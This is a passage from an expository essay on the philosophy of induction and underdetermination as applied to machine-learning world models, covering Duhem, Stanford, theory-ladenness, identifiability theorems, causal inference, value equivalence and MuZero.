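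Sterkenburg and Grünwald do not find this discouraging. Many standard algorithms take two inputs, the data and a set of hypotheses the user considers worth trying. Mathematicians can prove that, given enough data, such an algorithm will do nearly as well as the best hypothesis in the set. This guarantee holds only relative to the set. The later *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2023) states that there is no absolute justification for any particular choice of set.

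Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, argue that a preference for simple patterns suits most of the problems people care about. Almost no random data can be compressed. Of all strings of a given length, the proportion that a given program can shorten by k bits or more is at most 2¹⁻ᵏ, so fewer than one in 10²⁹ can be shortened by 100 bits or more. Real datasets often shrink by far more than that, so they don't resemble random draws from all possible datasets. A learner that prefers simple patterns should therefore do well on many of them.

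Neural networks appear to have such a preference. Goldblum and colleagues converted tables of data, on subjects such as airline delays, into small pictures, one per row, with one pixel per column. A convolutional network, whose design assumes that neighbouring pixels are related, still learned to classify these meaningless pictures well. The team also used untrained language models with random weights to generate strings of ten symbols. The models produced simple repeating strings exponentially more often than complicated ones.

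According to the same paper, people don't have to choose a learner's assumptions by hand, because data can help to select an inductive bias as well as a hypothesis. A program could try 100 million models and keep the one that does best on 20,000 held-back examples. With more than 99% probability, its score on those examples would differ from its true accuracy by less than 3.4 percentage points.

That guarantee requires the held-back examples to come from the same source as the cases the model will later be used on. Testing on emeralds from before t cannot show which model will do better after t. Real data have been compressible so far, but expecting the next dataset to be compressible is another inference from past to future, the kind Hume asked people to justify. Goldblum and colleagues have a good case against the claim that each subject needs its own specially designed learner. They have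 replaced many specific assumptions with one general one, a preference for simplicity, and it has worked very well.

### Blaming the right assumption

Duhem, a French physicist, pointed out in 1906 that scientists never test a hypothesis alone. To get a prediction O from a hypothesis H they also need auxiliary assumptions A₁ to Aₙ, for instance about their instruments. Logic then gives

If H and A₁ and … and Aₙ, then O.
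Not O.
Therefore at least one of H, A₁, …, Aₙ is false.

A failed prediction does not show scientists which of their assumptions is wrong. In the 1840s astronomers knew that Uranus was straying from the path that Newton's theory predicted. Urbain Le Verrier kept the theory and rejected the assumption that there were no further planets, and in 1846 observers found Neptune close to where he had said it would be. When Mercury also strayed, Le Verrier proposed another planet near the Sun, but nobody ever found it. This time Newton's theory was at fault, and general relativity accounted for the discrepancy in 1915. The two cases looked alike logically, so proposing a new planet was reasonable both times, even though it was right only for Uranus.

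The American philosopher Quine extended the point in 1951, arguing that people can keep believing any statement if they are willing to change enough of their other beliefs. Scorzato gives an everyday example. A scientist who gets an unwelcome result can always ask whether the apparatus was malfunctioning that day, but can test only a tiny fraction of such suspicions.

Duhem's problem arises whenever a world model's prediction fails, because the failure alone does not show which assumption was wrong. Suppose a robot's model predicts a firm grip and the cup slips. The model may be wrong about friction, the cup's weight or the position of the hand. Training adjusts weights across the network without identifying the wrong assumption, and a different optimiser would adjust them differently.

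Stanford's contribution, in a 2006 book, is historical. Scientists often accept a theory because it beats all the rivals they know of. He argues that they have repeatedly failed to think of theories that the evidence of their day supported just as well and that later scientists came to accept. Physicists of 1850 could not have weighed general relativity against Newton, because nobody had conceived of it. Bayes' rule shows where the difficulty lies. Let H₁ to Hₘ be the hypotheses that people have thought of, and U the possibility that the truth is something else. Then

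P(H₁ | D) = P(D | H₁)P(H₁) / [P(D | H₁)P(H₁) + … + P(D | Hₘ)P(Hₘ) + P(D | U)P(U)]

Nobody knows how to calculate the last term, because nobody can work out what an unknown theory predicts. Leaving it out makes every known theory look more probable than it should.

The usual reply is that few real rivals fit all the evidence equally well. Larry Laudan and Jarrett Leplin argued in 1991 that theories with the same observable consequences today may have different ones later, when scientists have better instruments or can derive new predictions from new background knowledge. Rivals that would match a theory forever are mostly contrived, for example by adding a particle that nothing can detect. Working scientists ignore these and usually struggle to find even one serious alternative that accounts for all the evidence.

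This is a strong answer to the idea that theory choice is arbitrary, a view Quine did not hold. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he expected practical criteria to lead in the long run to a single coherent account of the world. But scientists who dismiss the trick theories rely on a judgement about which theories deserve attention, and Scorzato observes that nobody has a definition that excludes the bad ones without also excluding many good ones.

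The reply is less effective against Stanford's argument, which requires only a rival that fits the evidence available now. Large neural networks change his problem but do not remove it. They can represent a vast number of functions that no scientist has thought of, but training produces only one of them and does not identify the others that would have fitted the data equally well.

### What an observer sees

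Goodman, Wolpert and Duhem all take the data for granted and ask what follows from them. Hanson, a philosopher of science, questioned whether the data can be taken for granted. In 1958 he asked readers to imagine Johannes Kepler and Tycho Brahe watching the dawn together. Kepler believes that the Earth turns, while Tycho believes that the Sun moves around the Earth. Hanson argued that in an important sense they do not see the same thing.

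Kuhn, a historian of science, argued in 1962 that scientists see their subject differently after a revolution in theory. Part of his evidence was a psychology experiment by Jerome Bruner and Leo Postman, who showed playing cards to people for a fraction of a second. A few of the cards were impossible, such as a red six of spades. At short exposures, people nearly always identified these as ordinary cards, without hesitation. With longer exposures, they began to feel that something was wrong, and most eventually worked out what it was.

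Philosophers call this theory-ladenness, a term with three meanings. It can mean that beliefs change how things look, which is the only sense that the playing cards support. It can also mean that beliefs change what a report means. A physicist who accepts relativity and one who accepts only Newtonian mechanics may both write down a "mass" and not mean quite the same quantity. Or it can mean that beliefs determine how much weight someone gives a reading, as when a doctor ignores a thermometer she thinks is faulty.

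Jerry Fodor, a philosopher of mind, challenged that part of the claim in 1984 with the Müller-Lyer illusion. Two lines have the same length, but the one with fins spreading outwards at its ends looks longer than the one with ordinary arrowheads, even after you have measured both. Fodor concluded that the visual system works largely without access to what the viewer believes. If so, Kepler and Tycho could see the same dawn despite their different beliefs about astronomy, and use it as evidence when they argued about them.

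Paul Churchland replied in 1988 that perception can change with enough practice. People who wear goggles that turn the visual world upside down are helpless at first, but can move about almost normally after some days or weeks. Fodor answered that adapting to goggles gave no reason to think that learning a new scientific theory would change how anything looks.

Fodor has the stronger argument about beliefs, at least for simple judgements such as the length of a line. But the illusion also shows that vision makes assumptions. On one common explanation, the visual system treats the fins as signs of depth, as if they were the corners of a room, and corrects the apparent length accordingly. Fodor accepted that perception relies on built-in assumptions, but argued that all people have the same ones, so observers can agree. Shared assumptions can also lead everyone to make the same mistake, as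 they do with the two lines.

Meta's robot model with its fixed encoder resembles Fodor's picture of the mind, because nothing the predictor learns can alter how the encoder represents a scene. Two robots with the same encoder would represent a scene the same way, and if the encoder could not distinguish a closed glass door from an open one, both would walk into the closed door. Models that train the encoder along with the predictor are closer to Churchland's picture, since a long run of errors can change how they represent a scene.

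Fodor's argument does not affect the claim that beliefs determine what data mean and how much they count. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theory and Observation in Science* (2009) gives the example of a thermometer. Its reading is evidence of a patient's temperature only if certain claims about how such thermometers respond are true, whether or not the person reading it has thought about them. A camera has no beliefs to distort its pictures, but anyone who uses them to measure distance relies on claims about its lens.

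The same article gives the now common reply that this need not be a problem. Correct assumptions behind a reading do no harm, and without assumptions a number in a notebook would not be evidence of anything. People can also test many of these assumptions, for instance by comparing thermometers of different designs. Such a test relies on further assumptions, but they need not be the ones in doubt. Theory-laden evidence is therefore open to challenge but not worthless.

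### Machine learning and the theory-free ideal

Some scientists and journalists have claimed that machine learning can draw conclusions from data without theory. The philosopher Mel Andrews calls this hope the theory-free ideal. *The Immortal Science of ML* (Andrews, 2025) argues that it rests on a confusion. Machine learning extrapolates from examples to new cases, which is induction, and induction, as Hume argued, needs background assumptions. Researchers make these assumptions when they formulate a problem, collect data, design and train a model, and decide whether it has succeeded, and those who try to do without theory make them without noticing.

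In an earlier version of the paper, Andrews (2024) compares two uses of machine learning in biology. AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, depends on biological knowledge throughout. Its inputs include sequences from related proteins, because amino acids that tend to change together during evolution are often in contact in the folded protein. Its designers built the network for this one task and gave it a training objective that penalises shapes violating the known geometry of the bonds between amino acids.

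The other case concerns gene activity in single cells. The measurements can have hundreds of thousands of dimensions, so biologists commonly compress them in two stages to a flat picture, in which clusters of dots seem to represent cell types. Tara Chari and Lior Pachter showed in 2021 how little such pictures can mean by forcing the data into arbitrary shapes, including a flower and an elephant. These shapes preserved the distances and groupings in the original data about as well as the standard pictures did, or better. Andrews compares the standard practice to a Rorschach test, in which people see what they are inclined to see.

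Two hand-picked cases cannot show that more theory generally brings better results, and AlphaFold also had an unusually good collection of known protein structures to learn from. But the cell pictures strongly support the narrower claim that the compression methods' assumptions about which distances to preserve shaped the result, even though nobody had chosen those assumptions for biological reasons.

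Termine, Ratti and Facchini (2025), in *Machine Learning and Theory-Ladenness*, think Andrews and others go too far. They compare machine learning with a standard model of epidemics, which divides a population into people who can catch a disease, people who have it and people who have recovered or died. Nobody could write its equations without knowing something about infection. A team that trains a network to predict the number of cases can ignore that knowledge and choose the network's settings by what lowers the error. Termine and colleagues call this "theory-indifference". They agree that scientists need theory to use the resulting model, and that theory may enter the model through its data.

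Much of this disagreement is over what "theory" means. Termine and colleagues mean the knowledge of a particular science, such as immunology, and they make a good case that builders can often do without it. Andrews also counts every assumption that makes generalisation possible. A network can be built without any knowledge of immunology and still have an inductive bias. When Sutton urges designers to leave out their knowledge of space and objects, he is asking for theory-indifference, which they can achieve even though they cannot remove every prior assumption.

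### A language model in 1633

Teppo Felin and Matthias Holweg, who study management and strategy, believe that people have something that learning from data cannot supply. In *Theory Is All You Need*, they calculate that a child hears about 36.5 million words in its first five years, while a large language model of early 2024 learned from about 13 trillion tokens. The child must therefore contribute a great deal that is not in the words. LeCun would answer that the child has also been looking at the world all that time. But Felin and Holweg's main claim is that people's theories lead them to seek out new data. The Wright brothers broke the problem of flight into lift, propulsion and steering, so they knew which experiments to do.

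To show what a learner without theories would miss, Felin and Holweg imagine a language model in 1633, the year of Galileo's trial, that has read everything published up to then. Most of those texts put a motionless Earth at the centre of the universe. They argue that the model would treat the most frequent view as true and call Galileo's belief delusional. They think it would be more likely to endorse Tycho Brahe's astrology, which was popular with educated readers. The Vatican Observatory has published a sympathetic account of the passage.

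The argument depends on the premise that a language model judges truth by counting mentions. Training does reward something like this in one situation. If a bare question about what moves is followed by "the Sun" in 95 of 100 texts and by "the Earth" in five, the model that predicts best will give "the Earth" a probability of 5%.

The frequency of an opinion in the training text matters, but it does not determine what a language model can work out. The model predicts each word from all the text before it. After a page of Copernicus, the next sentence is nearly always Copernican, so a good model also has to learn how a Copernican argues, even if the training text includes few copies of his book. It also has to predict the numbers in astronomical tables, and it would do this better by learning to calculate them than by remembering common phrases, though it could use Ptolemy's methods as easily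 as Copernicus's. Which view appears in its answers would depend on the wording of the question and on any later training that rewarded some answers over others.

Galileo is also an awkward example, because the evidence in 1633 was mixed. His telescope observations had made Ptolemy's system very hard to defend, but they had not ruled out Tycho's, in which the planets circle the Sun while the Sun circles the Earth. A model that weighed every published argument fairly might still not have favored Galileo's view, so that result would not show that it had been counting how often each view was mentioned.

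The comparison is also uneven because Galileo had a telescope, while the imagined model has only books. A scholar limited to the same books might well have sided with the majority too. The example better supports Silver and Sutton's proposal that AI systems test inherited ideas against the world. Felin and Holweg limit their claims to the AI of their day and say in a footnote that future systems might reproduce the reasoning they describe as human.

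Researchers could test the premise that language models judge claims by how often they are mentioned. They could train two models on the same books from before 1633, but include ten copies of every textbook that puts the Earth at the centre in one model's training data. They would then give both models Galileo's reports of his telescope observations and ask which system the reports favour. If the premise is right, the extra copies should change the answer even though both models have the observations. If the two models gave the same answer, something other than the number of mentions would have decided it.

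## The view that the kind of data matters more than the amount

Some researchers think that what any learner can find out depends less on the amount of data than on which situations the data come from, which instruments recorded them, and whether anyone intervened. For example, Galileo could choose where to point his telescope, while a model trained on every book available in 1633 would have been limited to what other people had chosen to observe.

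These researchers agree with LeCun and Sutton that data can lead a learner to a correct theory, and with Duhem and Stanford that the available data often fit several theories. They also have theorems that specify when more data would help. Yuan and Liu, whose circling object appeared earlier as an example of non-identifiability, have the most detailed theorems about physical laws.

### Two laws and one orbit

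In that example, the inverse-square law gives an inward acceleration of 1/r² and the spring-like law gives r. Both equal 1 at radius 1, so a recording of the circular orbit fits both laws equally well.

To measure how wrong a learner could be, Yuan and Liu define a distance between laws. They take the difference between the two accelerations at every radius from 1 to 2, square it and average it:

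ρ² = ∫₁² (r − 1/r²)² dr = 21/8 − 2 ln 2 ≈ 1.24

A learner that has seen only the circular orbit must give the same answer whichever law is true, because its data are the same in both cases. The average of the two laws lies halfway between them, so its squared error is 1.24/4, or about 0.31, in either case. No learner can guarantee a smaller error from these data. However, the average is certain to be false because it matches neither law. A learner that picks one of the two laws at random will be exactly right half the time, but its squared error averages 0.62.

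Releasing the object from rest at radius 2, as described earlier, makes the predicted radii differ by Δ ≈ 0.138 at time 0.4. Suppose the learner repeats the release n times, averages the readings and picks the law whose prediction is closer. It picks the wrong law when the error in the average exceeds half the gap, and in the wrong direction. If each reading has a random error with standard deviation σ, this happens with probability

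P(wrong) = Φ(−√n Δ / 2σ)

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. With σ = 0.1, sixteen releases reduce the chance of a wrong choice from about one in four to 0.3%. For the circular orbit Δ is zero, so the formula gives 50% for every n. The amount of data enters the formula as n and the kind of data as Δ, and no value of n can make up for a Δ of zero.

The details of an experiment matter too. Yuan and Liu calculated how many releases would bring the chance of a wrong choice down to 1%, using the same sensor:

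| Release radius | Time of reading | Gap between predictions | Releases needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.035 | 179 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.138 | 12 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.304 | 3 |
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.018 | 679 |

An unlucky choice of starting radius can make the experiment useless. If the object starts from rest at a radius of about 1.031, both laws predict the same radius at time 0.6, although the object takes a different path under each. Repeating that reading would never distinguish the laws. Adding a reading at time 0.3 would, but the predictions differ so little at that time that the learner would need 22,772 releases.

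### When experiments are enough

Yuan and Liu generalise the example. A "world" w in their theory consists of a law and a sensor, and an apparatus A is a list of permitted experiments. Let mₐ(w) be the reading that experiment a would give in world w if there were no noise. Two worlds w and v are equivalent if

mₐ(w) = mₐ(v) for every a in A

Let κ be the greatest distance between the laws of any two equivalent worlds, and let R(B) be the smallest worst-case squared error that any learner can guarantee when it has a budget of B to spend on experiments. Then

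R(B) ≥ κ²/4 for every B

Yuan and Liu call this the ambiguity floor. The proof follows the reasoning about the circular orbit. Two equivalent worlds produce the same data, so the learner gives the same answers in both, and no answer can be closer than κ/2 to both laws.

They also prove a more encouraging result, which they call experimental completeness:

κ = 0 if and only if R(B) → 0 as B → ∞

A learner with a large enough budget can get arbitrarily close to the true law if and only if every two worlds with different laws give different readings in at least one permitted experiment. The proof constructs such a learner, which stores a finite list of candidate worlds, computes the predictions for each, and chooses the candidate whose predictions best match the averaged readings. For realistic problems, the list could be far too long to search.

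Both theorems require the learner to know beforehand a class of candidate worlds that includes the true one. The class must be compact, which means roughly that for any desired accuracy, a finite number of candidates can stand in for all the rest. Someone must also declare the list of experiments, and the noise must follow a normal distribution of known size.

These conditions rule out many of the hypotheses that worried Goodman. Every law in Yuan and Liu's theory is the same at all times, so the candidates exclude a pull that is inverse-square until some date t and spring-like afterwards. The completeness result therefore shows how much experiments can achieve once a learner has suitable prior assumptions, and does not refute the view that learners need them. Yuan and Liu state that their guarantees do not cover learning from passive video or cases where the truth is not among the candidates.

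Yuan and Liu's work also bears on LeCun's comparison of bytes. The argument from the senses depends on the mutual information between the data and the true theory, but even that can be the wrong thing to count. They describe an object that moves across a plane at constant velocity. Its horizontal velocity takes one of four small values, its vertical velocity is either 1 or −1, and the sensor records only horizontal position. The readings can supply two bits about the object's motion, but never the one bit that gives its vertical direction, which would remove most of the error.

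The choice of sensor also affects how much data a learner needs to reach a given accuracy. Suppose a learner has to recover an unknown law for how an object moves along a line, knowing only a limit on the object's speed and on how sharply that speed changes from place to place. If the learner can measure only positions, halving its typical error requires about 32 times as much data in the worst case. If it can measure velocity directly, it needs about eight times as much. With only positions, it must estimate velocity from how far the object moves between measurements. If the interval is too short, noise hides the movement, and if it is too long, the object has moved to where the law is different.

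### An object of known size

Some ambiguities survive every possible push or release, because they come from the sensor. Yuan and Liu consider a quantity x that decays towards zero and responds with unknown strength g to a push u, while a sensor of unknown sensitivity c produces the reading y:

dx/dt = −x + gu
y = cx

Suppose that c times g equals 1. Multiplying the first equation by c then gives

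dy/dt = −y + u

Neither g nor c appears in this equation, so the value of g does not affect the readings, whatever pattern of pushes an experimenter uses. A world model trained on the readings could predict all future readings perfectly and still be wrong about how strongly a push moves the object.

In Yuan and Liu's version, c lies between 0.75 and 1.25, and no amount of pushing can bring the average squared error in the law below 0.0076. Holding the object at a position known to be x = 1 removes this limit, because the reading there is c plus noise. In their simulation, one such reading reduced the error to 0.0020, and 1,024 readings reduced it to 0.0000025. The model's predictions of sensor readings did not improve, because they were already perfect.

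Single-camera video has a similar ambiguity. If every length in a scene doubled, along with the camera's distance and the strength of gravity, every frame would look the same. A viewer who knows how fast things fall on Earth can tell a model village from a real one when something drops off a roof. A learner trying to discover the strength of gravity from the film has no such reference for scale, but a robot can compare objects with its own arm if it knows the arm's length.

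### Finding the hidden variables

Yuan and Liu assume that the quantities to look for, such as position and velocity, are already known. A world model trained on pixels has to identify such quantities itself. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that unlabelled images are not enough for this without assumptions about both the models and the data.

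Suppose that two or more independent factors z determine each picture. The theorem states that there are infinitely many reversible functions f for which f(z) has exactly the same probability distribution as z, although almost everywhere each component of f(z) depends on every component of z. For example, let the factors be an object's size s and its brightness b, measured in units that make each a standard normal variable. Now define

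p = (s + b)/√2
q = (s − b)/√2

These new variables are also independent and standard normal. A process that picks p and q at random and draws the corresponding picture will produce the same pictures, equally often, as one that picks s and b, so no collection of pictures can show which pair of variables the world varies separately. A robot that could dim the lights would find out quickly, because brightness would change while size stayed the same.

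Locatello and colleagues also trained more than 12,000 models on seven sets of simple pictures, using six methods designed to separate such factors. The choice of method explained only 37% of the variation in how well the models separated them. The method and the strength of its main setting together explained 59%, and the rest came from the random numbers used to start training. The team found no reliable way to pick out the successful models without knowing the true factors.

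The theorem covers separate still pictures. Locatello and colleagues suggest that the order of events in time, partial labels or interaction with the scene could overcome the problem, and recent work on JEPAs has examined two of these remedies. *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* (2026) studies a JEPA that prevents collapse with SIGReg, which pushes representations towards a round Gaussian cloud. It proves that such a model recovers the world's hidden variables in linear form if and only if those variables are themselves Gaussian. Whether passive prediction succeeds therefore depends on how the hidden variables are distributed, which the designers have to guess correctly. Even then, the model recovers the variables only up to a rotation, so it might still represent p and q instead of size and brightness.

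Actions can remove that remaining ambiguity. Liu, Huang and Shi (2026), in *I Act Therefore I Am*, prove that a JEPA can recover each of d hidden variables separately, apart from their order and scale, if it observes the effects of 2d + 1 sufficiently different actions. If the variables have Gaussian noise, for example, an action can change each variable's mean and variance, which gives 2d quantities, and one more action serves as a baseline. Five actions would therefore be enough for two variables, such as size and brightness. The theorem also requires the camera to capture everything about the variables, a condition that fails in most scenes when one object passes behind another. In the paper's simulations, the method tolerated moderate violations of the theorem's conditions.

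### Seeing and doing

A learner that has found the right variables may still not know which of them affect which. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) builds on the computer scientist Judea Pearl's division of causal questions into three levels: seeing, doing and imagining. One of its examples has just two variables, whether a patient takes a treatment and whether the patient recovers.

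Suppose that hospital records show equal numbers of patients in all four categories: treated and recovered, treated and not recovered, untreated and recovered, and untreated and not recovered. The treatment might be useless, with one coin toss determining who takes it and another determining who recovers. But the same records could come from a hospital with four equally common types of patient:

| Type of patient | Takes the treatment | Recovers | Would recover if treated |
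|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | No | No |
| B | No | No | Yes |
| C | No | Yes | Yes |
| D | Yes | Yes | Yes |

In both hospitals, half the treated patients recover. If doctors treated everyone, half would recover in the hospital where the treatment is useless and three-quarters in the other. There, the treatment helps only patients of type B, who never take it. In Pearl's notation, P(recovery | treated) is 1/2 in both hospitals, while P(recovery | do(treated)) is 1/2 in the first and 3/4 in the second.

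Records can also make a harmful drug look helpful. In another example, 74% of the patients who took a drug survived, compared with 32% of those who didn't. But only 25% would survive if every patient took the drug, and 40% would if nobody did. The patients who took it did better because doctors mostly gave it to those with high blood pressure, who all had a natural resistance to the disease.

According to the causal hierarchy theorem, this gap between seeing and doing is normal. For any causal model, Bareinboim and colleagues show how to build another that gives the same probabilities for everything an onlooker could record but predicts a different result for some intervention. Experiments have a similar limit. For almost every causal model, there is another that predicts the same outcomes for all experiments but differs on what would have happened to particular patients if they had been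 treated differently.

The theorem still allows people to learn about causes by watching. Bareinboim and colleagues stress that assumptions about the causal structure often make this possible. If a statistician knew that, apart from chance, the doctors in the drug example decided by blood pressure alone, they could compare treated and untreated patients with similar blood pressure, weight each group by its size, and calculate the true survival rates of 25% and 40% from the records. Prior knowledge can take the place of an experiment, but the statistician cannot learn from the records that the doctors considered nothing else.

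A model can predict more of the same records without any of this information. An agent that has to cope with change does need it, as Richens and Everitt (2024) show in *Robust agents learn causal world models*. In their example, a doctor moves to a ward where the patients have received a treatment that cures some diseases and has side effects. The doctor knows about the treatment but cannot practise on the new patients first. They prove that an agent that makes nearly optimal decisions under a large enough set of such changes must have learned an approximate causal model of its environment. The closer the agent's decisions are to optimal, the more accurate the model must be.

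Their proof recovers the causal model from the agent's decisions. Imagine a simulated ward in which 20% of the patients have a disease, and a doctor who scores a point for each correct guess about who has it. With no other information, the doctor should guess "healthy". Now suppose that a researcher gives the disease to a random fraction q of the patients and tells the doctor the value of q. The doctor should switch to guessing "ill" when

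q + (1 − q) × 0.2 = 0.5

which happens at q = 0.375. Anyone who sees the doctor switch at that point can work out that the original rate was 20%. If the switch comes at a different point after all the patients have taken some drug, the drug affects the disease. Enough tests of this kind reveal the whole causal structure that matters to the doctor's score.

This theorem holds for any architecture and training method, but it requires an agent that can cope with interventions on every variable in its environment, and no existing robot comes close to that. Richens and Everitt expect an agent that copes with fewer interventions to have less complete causal knowledge. Their proof also assumes that the agent's decisions do not alter the environment, although they think the proof could be extended. The theorem does not show how to build a robust agent. If the training data fit several causal models,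 as the hospital records do, training on them may not produce one.

### Accidental experiments in video

LeCun could fairly reply that nobody proposes to train a world model only on data from a single circular orbit. Ordinary video shows cups falling, doors slamming and people pushing things, so it already contains a huge number of experiments carried out by other people.

This reply works for the two laws of attraction. Suppose a second object circles the same centre at radius 2. Under the inverse-square law, it takes 2√2 (about 2.8) times as long to complete an orbit as the object at radius 1. Under the spring-like law, both take the same time. A learner could therefore distinguish the laws just by watching, if it assumed that both objects obey the same one. Yuan and Liu's floor depends on whether the data include situations in which the laws disagree, and these may occur naturally as well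 as in experiments.

People's actions are harder to use, because people act for reasons that a recording may not show. The misleading drug records were full of deliberate interventions by doctors. *Learning Implicit Causal World Models from Multi-Agent Demonstrations* (Ghosh, Paleja and Campbell, 2026) describes a similar problem on the road. Cars move off together when a light turns green, so a self-driving car's model might learn to accelerate in response to the car beside it rather than to the light.

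They tested a remedy in three simulated games in which several agents coordinate. With probability σ, an agent took a random action instead of the one an expert would choose. As σ increased, the models learned the environment's rules more accurately, and their errors when the agents behaved in unfamiliar ways fell by up to a factor of 100. Across 1,240 trained models, the amount of randomness accounted for the apparent benefit of having a better causal diagram. When the models could see the whole game, a model without a diagram did as well as one with a diagram built in. A diagram helped only when models saw part of the game or faced an unfamiliar layout, and models did worse with an incorrect diagram than with no diagram.

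This is good evidence that the kind of data can matter more than built-in structure, at least in small games. Nobody can increase σ in existing videos, though people do fumble, change their minds and behave differently from each other.

Those differences between people can be useful. Schur (2026), in *Identifying Latent Actions and Dynamics from Offline Data via Demonstrator Diversity*, gives the example of a film of a television that keeps changing channel. The film doesn't show whether the television is broken or someone out of frame is using a remote control. Suppose there are such films for many viewers, each labelled with the viewer's name. The television is probably at fault if the channel changes equally often for everyone, but if it changes much more often for some viewers than for others, they are probably changing it themselves.

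Schur writes the probability of the next picture o′, given the current picture o and the viewer e, as a sum over the possible hidden actions a:

P(o′ | o, e) = Σₐ P(o′ | o, a) P(a | o, e)

He proves that a learner can recover the effects of the actions and each viewer's habits, but not the names of the actions, if the viewers' habits are varied enough. The learner must know how many actions there are and have at least that many viewers. Viewers must also affect the next picture only through their actions, so the theorem would not apply if, for example, restless viewers were more likely to have broken televisions. Most online video lacks reliable information about who is acting, and there is no assurance that different actors' surroundings work in the same way.

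Irrelevant movement also makes learning from video harder. In *Towards Principled Representation Learning from Videos for Reinforcement Learning*, Misra, Saran and colleagues (2024) prove that when people or cars move in the background, learning from video can require exponentially more examples than learning from recordings that include the actions. This is a worst case, but experiments have found a similar problem. *Latent Action Learning Requires Supervision in the Presence of Distractors* (2025) reports that a method for inferring hidden actions from video did badly when the scene contained distracting movement correlated with the actions. A modified method doubled performance but did not close the gap. Supplying the true actions for as little as 2.5% of the data improved performance markedly further.

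Combining a large amount of video with a small amount of data that records the actions taken has therefore worked best so far. Meta trained V-JEPA 2 this way to plan for robot arms.

Passive data can also teach an agent how to experiment. In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained an agent to imitate recordings of an expert who faced a new system of five linked variables each time. The expert changed each variable in turn to see what it affected, then used the results to make a chosen variable as large as possible. In the training recordings, variable D never influenced variable E. The researchers then gave the agent systems in which D strongly influenced E. The agent experimented as the expert had done, discovered the link and used it to score nearly as high as possible. This no longer worked when the agent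 could only observe a new system and not intervene in it.

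## The view that a world model need only predict well

LeCun, Yuan and Liu, and their critics disagree about how a learner could reach the correct theory of its surroundings, but they all treat a correct theory as worth having. Some philosophers and engineers think a world model needs only to predict correctly, whether or not its internal workings resemble anything in the world.

### Van Fraassen on the aim of science

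The philosopher Bas van Fraassen gave this view its best-known form in *The Scientific Image* (1980). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructive Empiricism* (2008), he holds that science aims at theories that are empirically adequate, and that "acceptance of a theory involves as belief only that it is empirically adequate". A theory is empirically adequate if all its claims about observable things are true, whether or not its claims about unobservable things are. A physicist can therefore use the theory of electrons to design circuits without believing that electrons exist.

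One of van Fraassen's examples is Newton's belief in absolute space. In one version of Newton's theory the solar system is at rest in absolute space, and in another it moves through that space at a constant speed. Both versions predict the same motions forever. Van Fraassen thinks that a scientist can accept Newton's mechanics without choosing between them.

His standard is still demanding. "Observable" means that a person in the right place could perceive the thing unaided, even if no one ever has, so dinosaurs count and electrons don't. The two laws of attraction that share a circular orbit cannot both be empirically adequate, because they predict different motions in other cases, whether or not anyone ever observes those motions. A model that fits its training data, or test data from the same source, may fall far short of this standard.

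Constructive empiricism has few adherents, though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy still describes it as highly influential. Its critics argue that a theory's success would be a miracle if the theory were not at least roughly true. Van Fraassen answered that scientists discard theories that fail, so the success of the remaining theories is no surprise. Training similarly removes whatever predicts badly from a network. But this explains only why the remaining theories and the trained network fit past cases, and anyone who relies on a world model needs to know whether it will predict new cases well.

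The philosopher John Norton complains in *Constructive empiricism* that van Fraassen gives no guide to which theories deserve acceptance. A machine learner has the same problem. Goodman's green and grue hypotheses are both about the colours of stones, which are observable, so a learner that doesn't aim at truth about unobservable things such as electrons still needs an inductive bias to choose between them.

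### Two models and one cup

Engineers often require less of a model than van Fraassen does. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) argues that a model need only capture the properties that matter for its purpose. For planning, those are the properties that affect which action the agent should choose.

Suppose a robot has to push a plastic cup along a tray, either gently or hard. The cup ends up at the left end of the tray, at the right end or on the floor. The robot scores 10 points if the cup stays on the tray and nothing if it falls.

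| | Left end | Right end | Floor | Expected points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gentle push, in reality | 80% | 10% | 10% | 9 |
| Gentle push, in the model | 10% | 80% | 10% | 9 |
| Hard push, in reality | 30% | 20% | 50% | 5 |
| Hard push, in the model | 20% | 30% | 50% | 5 |

The model is badly wrong about where a gentle push sends the cup. Yet a robot that plans with it will correctly choose the gentle push and predict the right number of points.

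Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, turned this idea into a definition. Let a policy π be a rule for choosing actions, and let v be a function that gives each state of the world a value. The Bellman update, named after the mathematician Richard Bellman, calculates how good a state s is by looking one step ahead:

(T_π v)(s) = E[r + γv(s′)]

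Here r is the immediate reward, s′ is the next state, and γ reduces the weight of later rewards. The expectation E depends on the model, which supplies the probabilities of r and s′. Two models are value equivalent for a set of policies Π and a set of functions V if they give the same update for every π in Π and every v in V. In the table, with no immediate reward and no discounting, the update is the expected number of points.

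The principle is most useful when a model is too small to represent everything. A model that learns to predict every change in its surroundings uses capacity on details that never affect a decision. Grimm and colleagues prove that the model that best fits the observed changes can get the values wrong even when the learner could have represented one that gets them all right. In their experiments on simple tasks, such as catching a falling object and balancing a pole, planning generally worked better with value-equivalent models than with models trained to fit the observed changes, especially when the models were very restricted. However, the designers' choice of Π and V is an inductive bias because it determines which mistakes count.

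### MuZero

DeepMind's game-playing program MuZero, published in *Nature* in 2020, is the best-known system of this kind. Its predecessor AlphaZero looked ahead using the rules of Go, chess or shogi (Japanese chess), while MuZero uses a learned model instead.

*What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) describes how MuZero works. One network turns the current position into an internal state, a list of numbers. A second takes that state and a possible move, and outputs a reward and a new internal state. A third estimates how well the game will go from any internal state and which moves look promising. To choose a move, MuZero searches a tree of these imagined states and favours the moves the search visited most often.

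In training, the program takes a stretch of a real game, runs the model K steps forward along the moves actually played, and adds up the errors:

L = Σₖ (reward error + value error + policy error), for k from 0 to K

The reward target is the reward MuZero received, and the policy target is how often the search tried each move. The value target combines the next few real rewards with the search's estimate of later rewards. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that the step from one internal state to the next has no target of its own. Nothing in the training loss requires an internal state to resemble the board.

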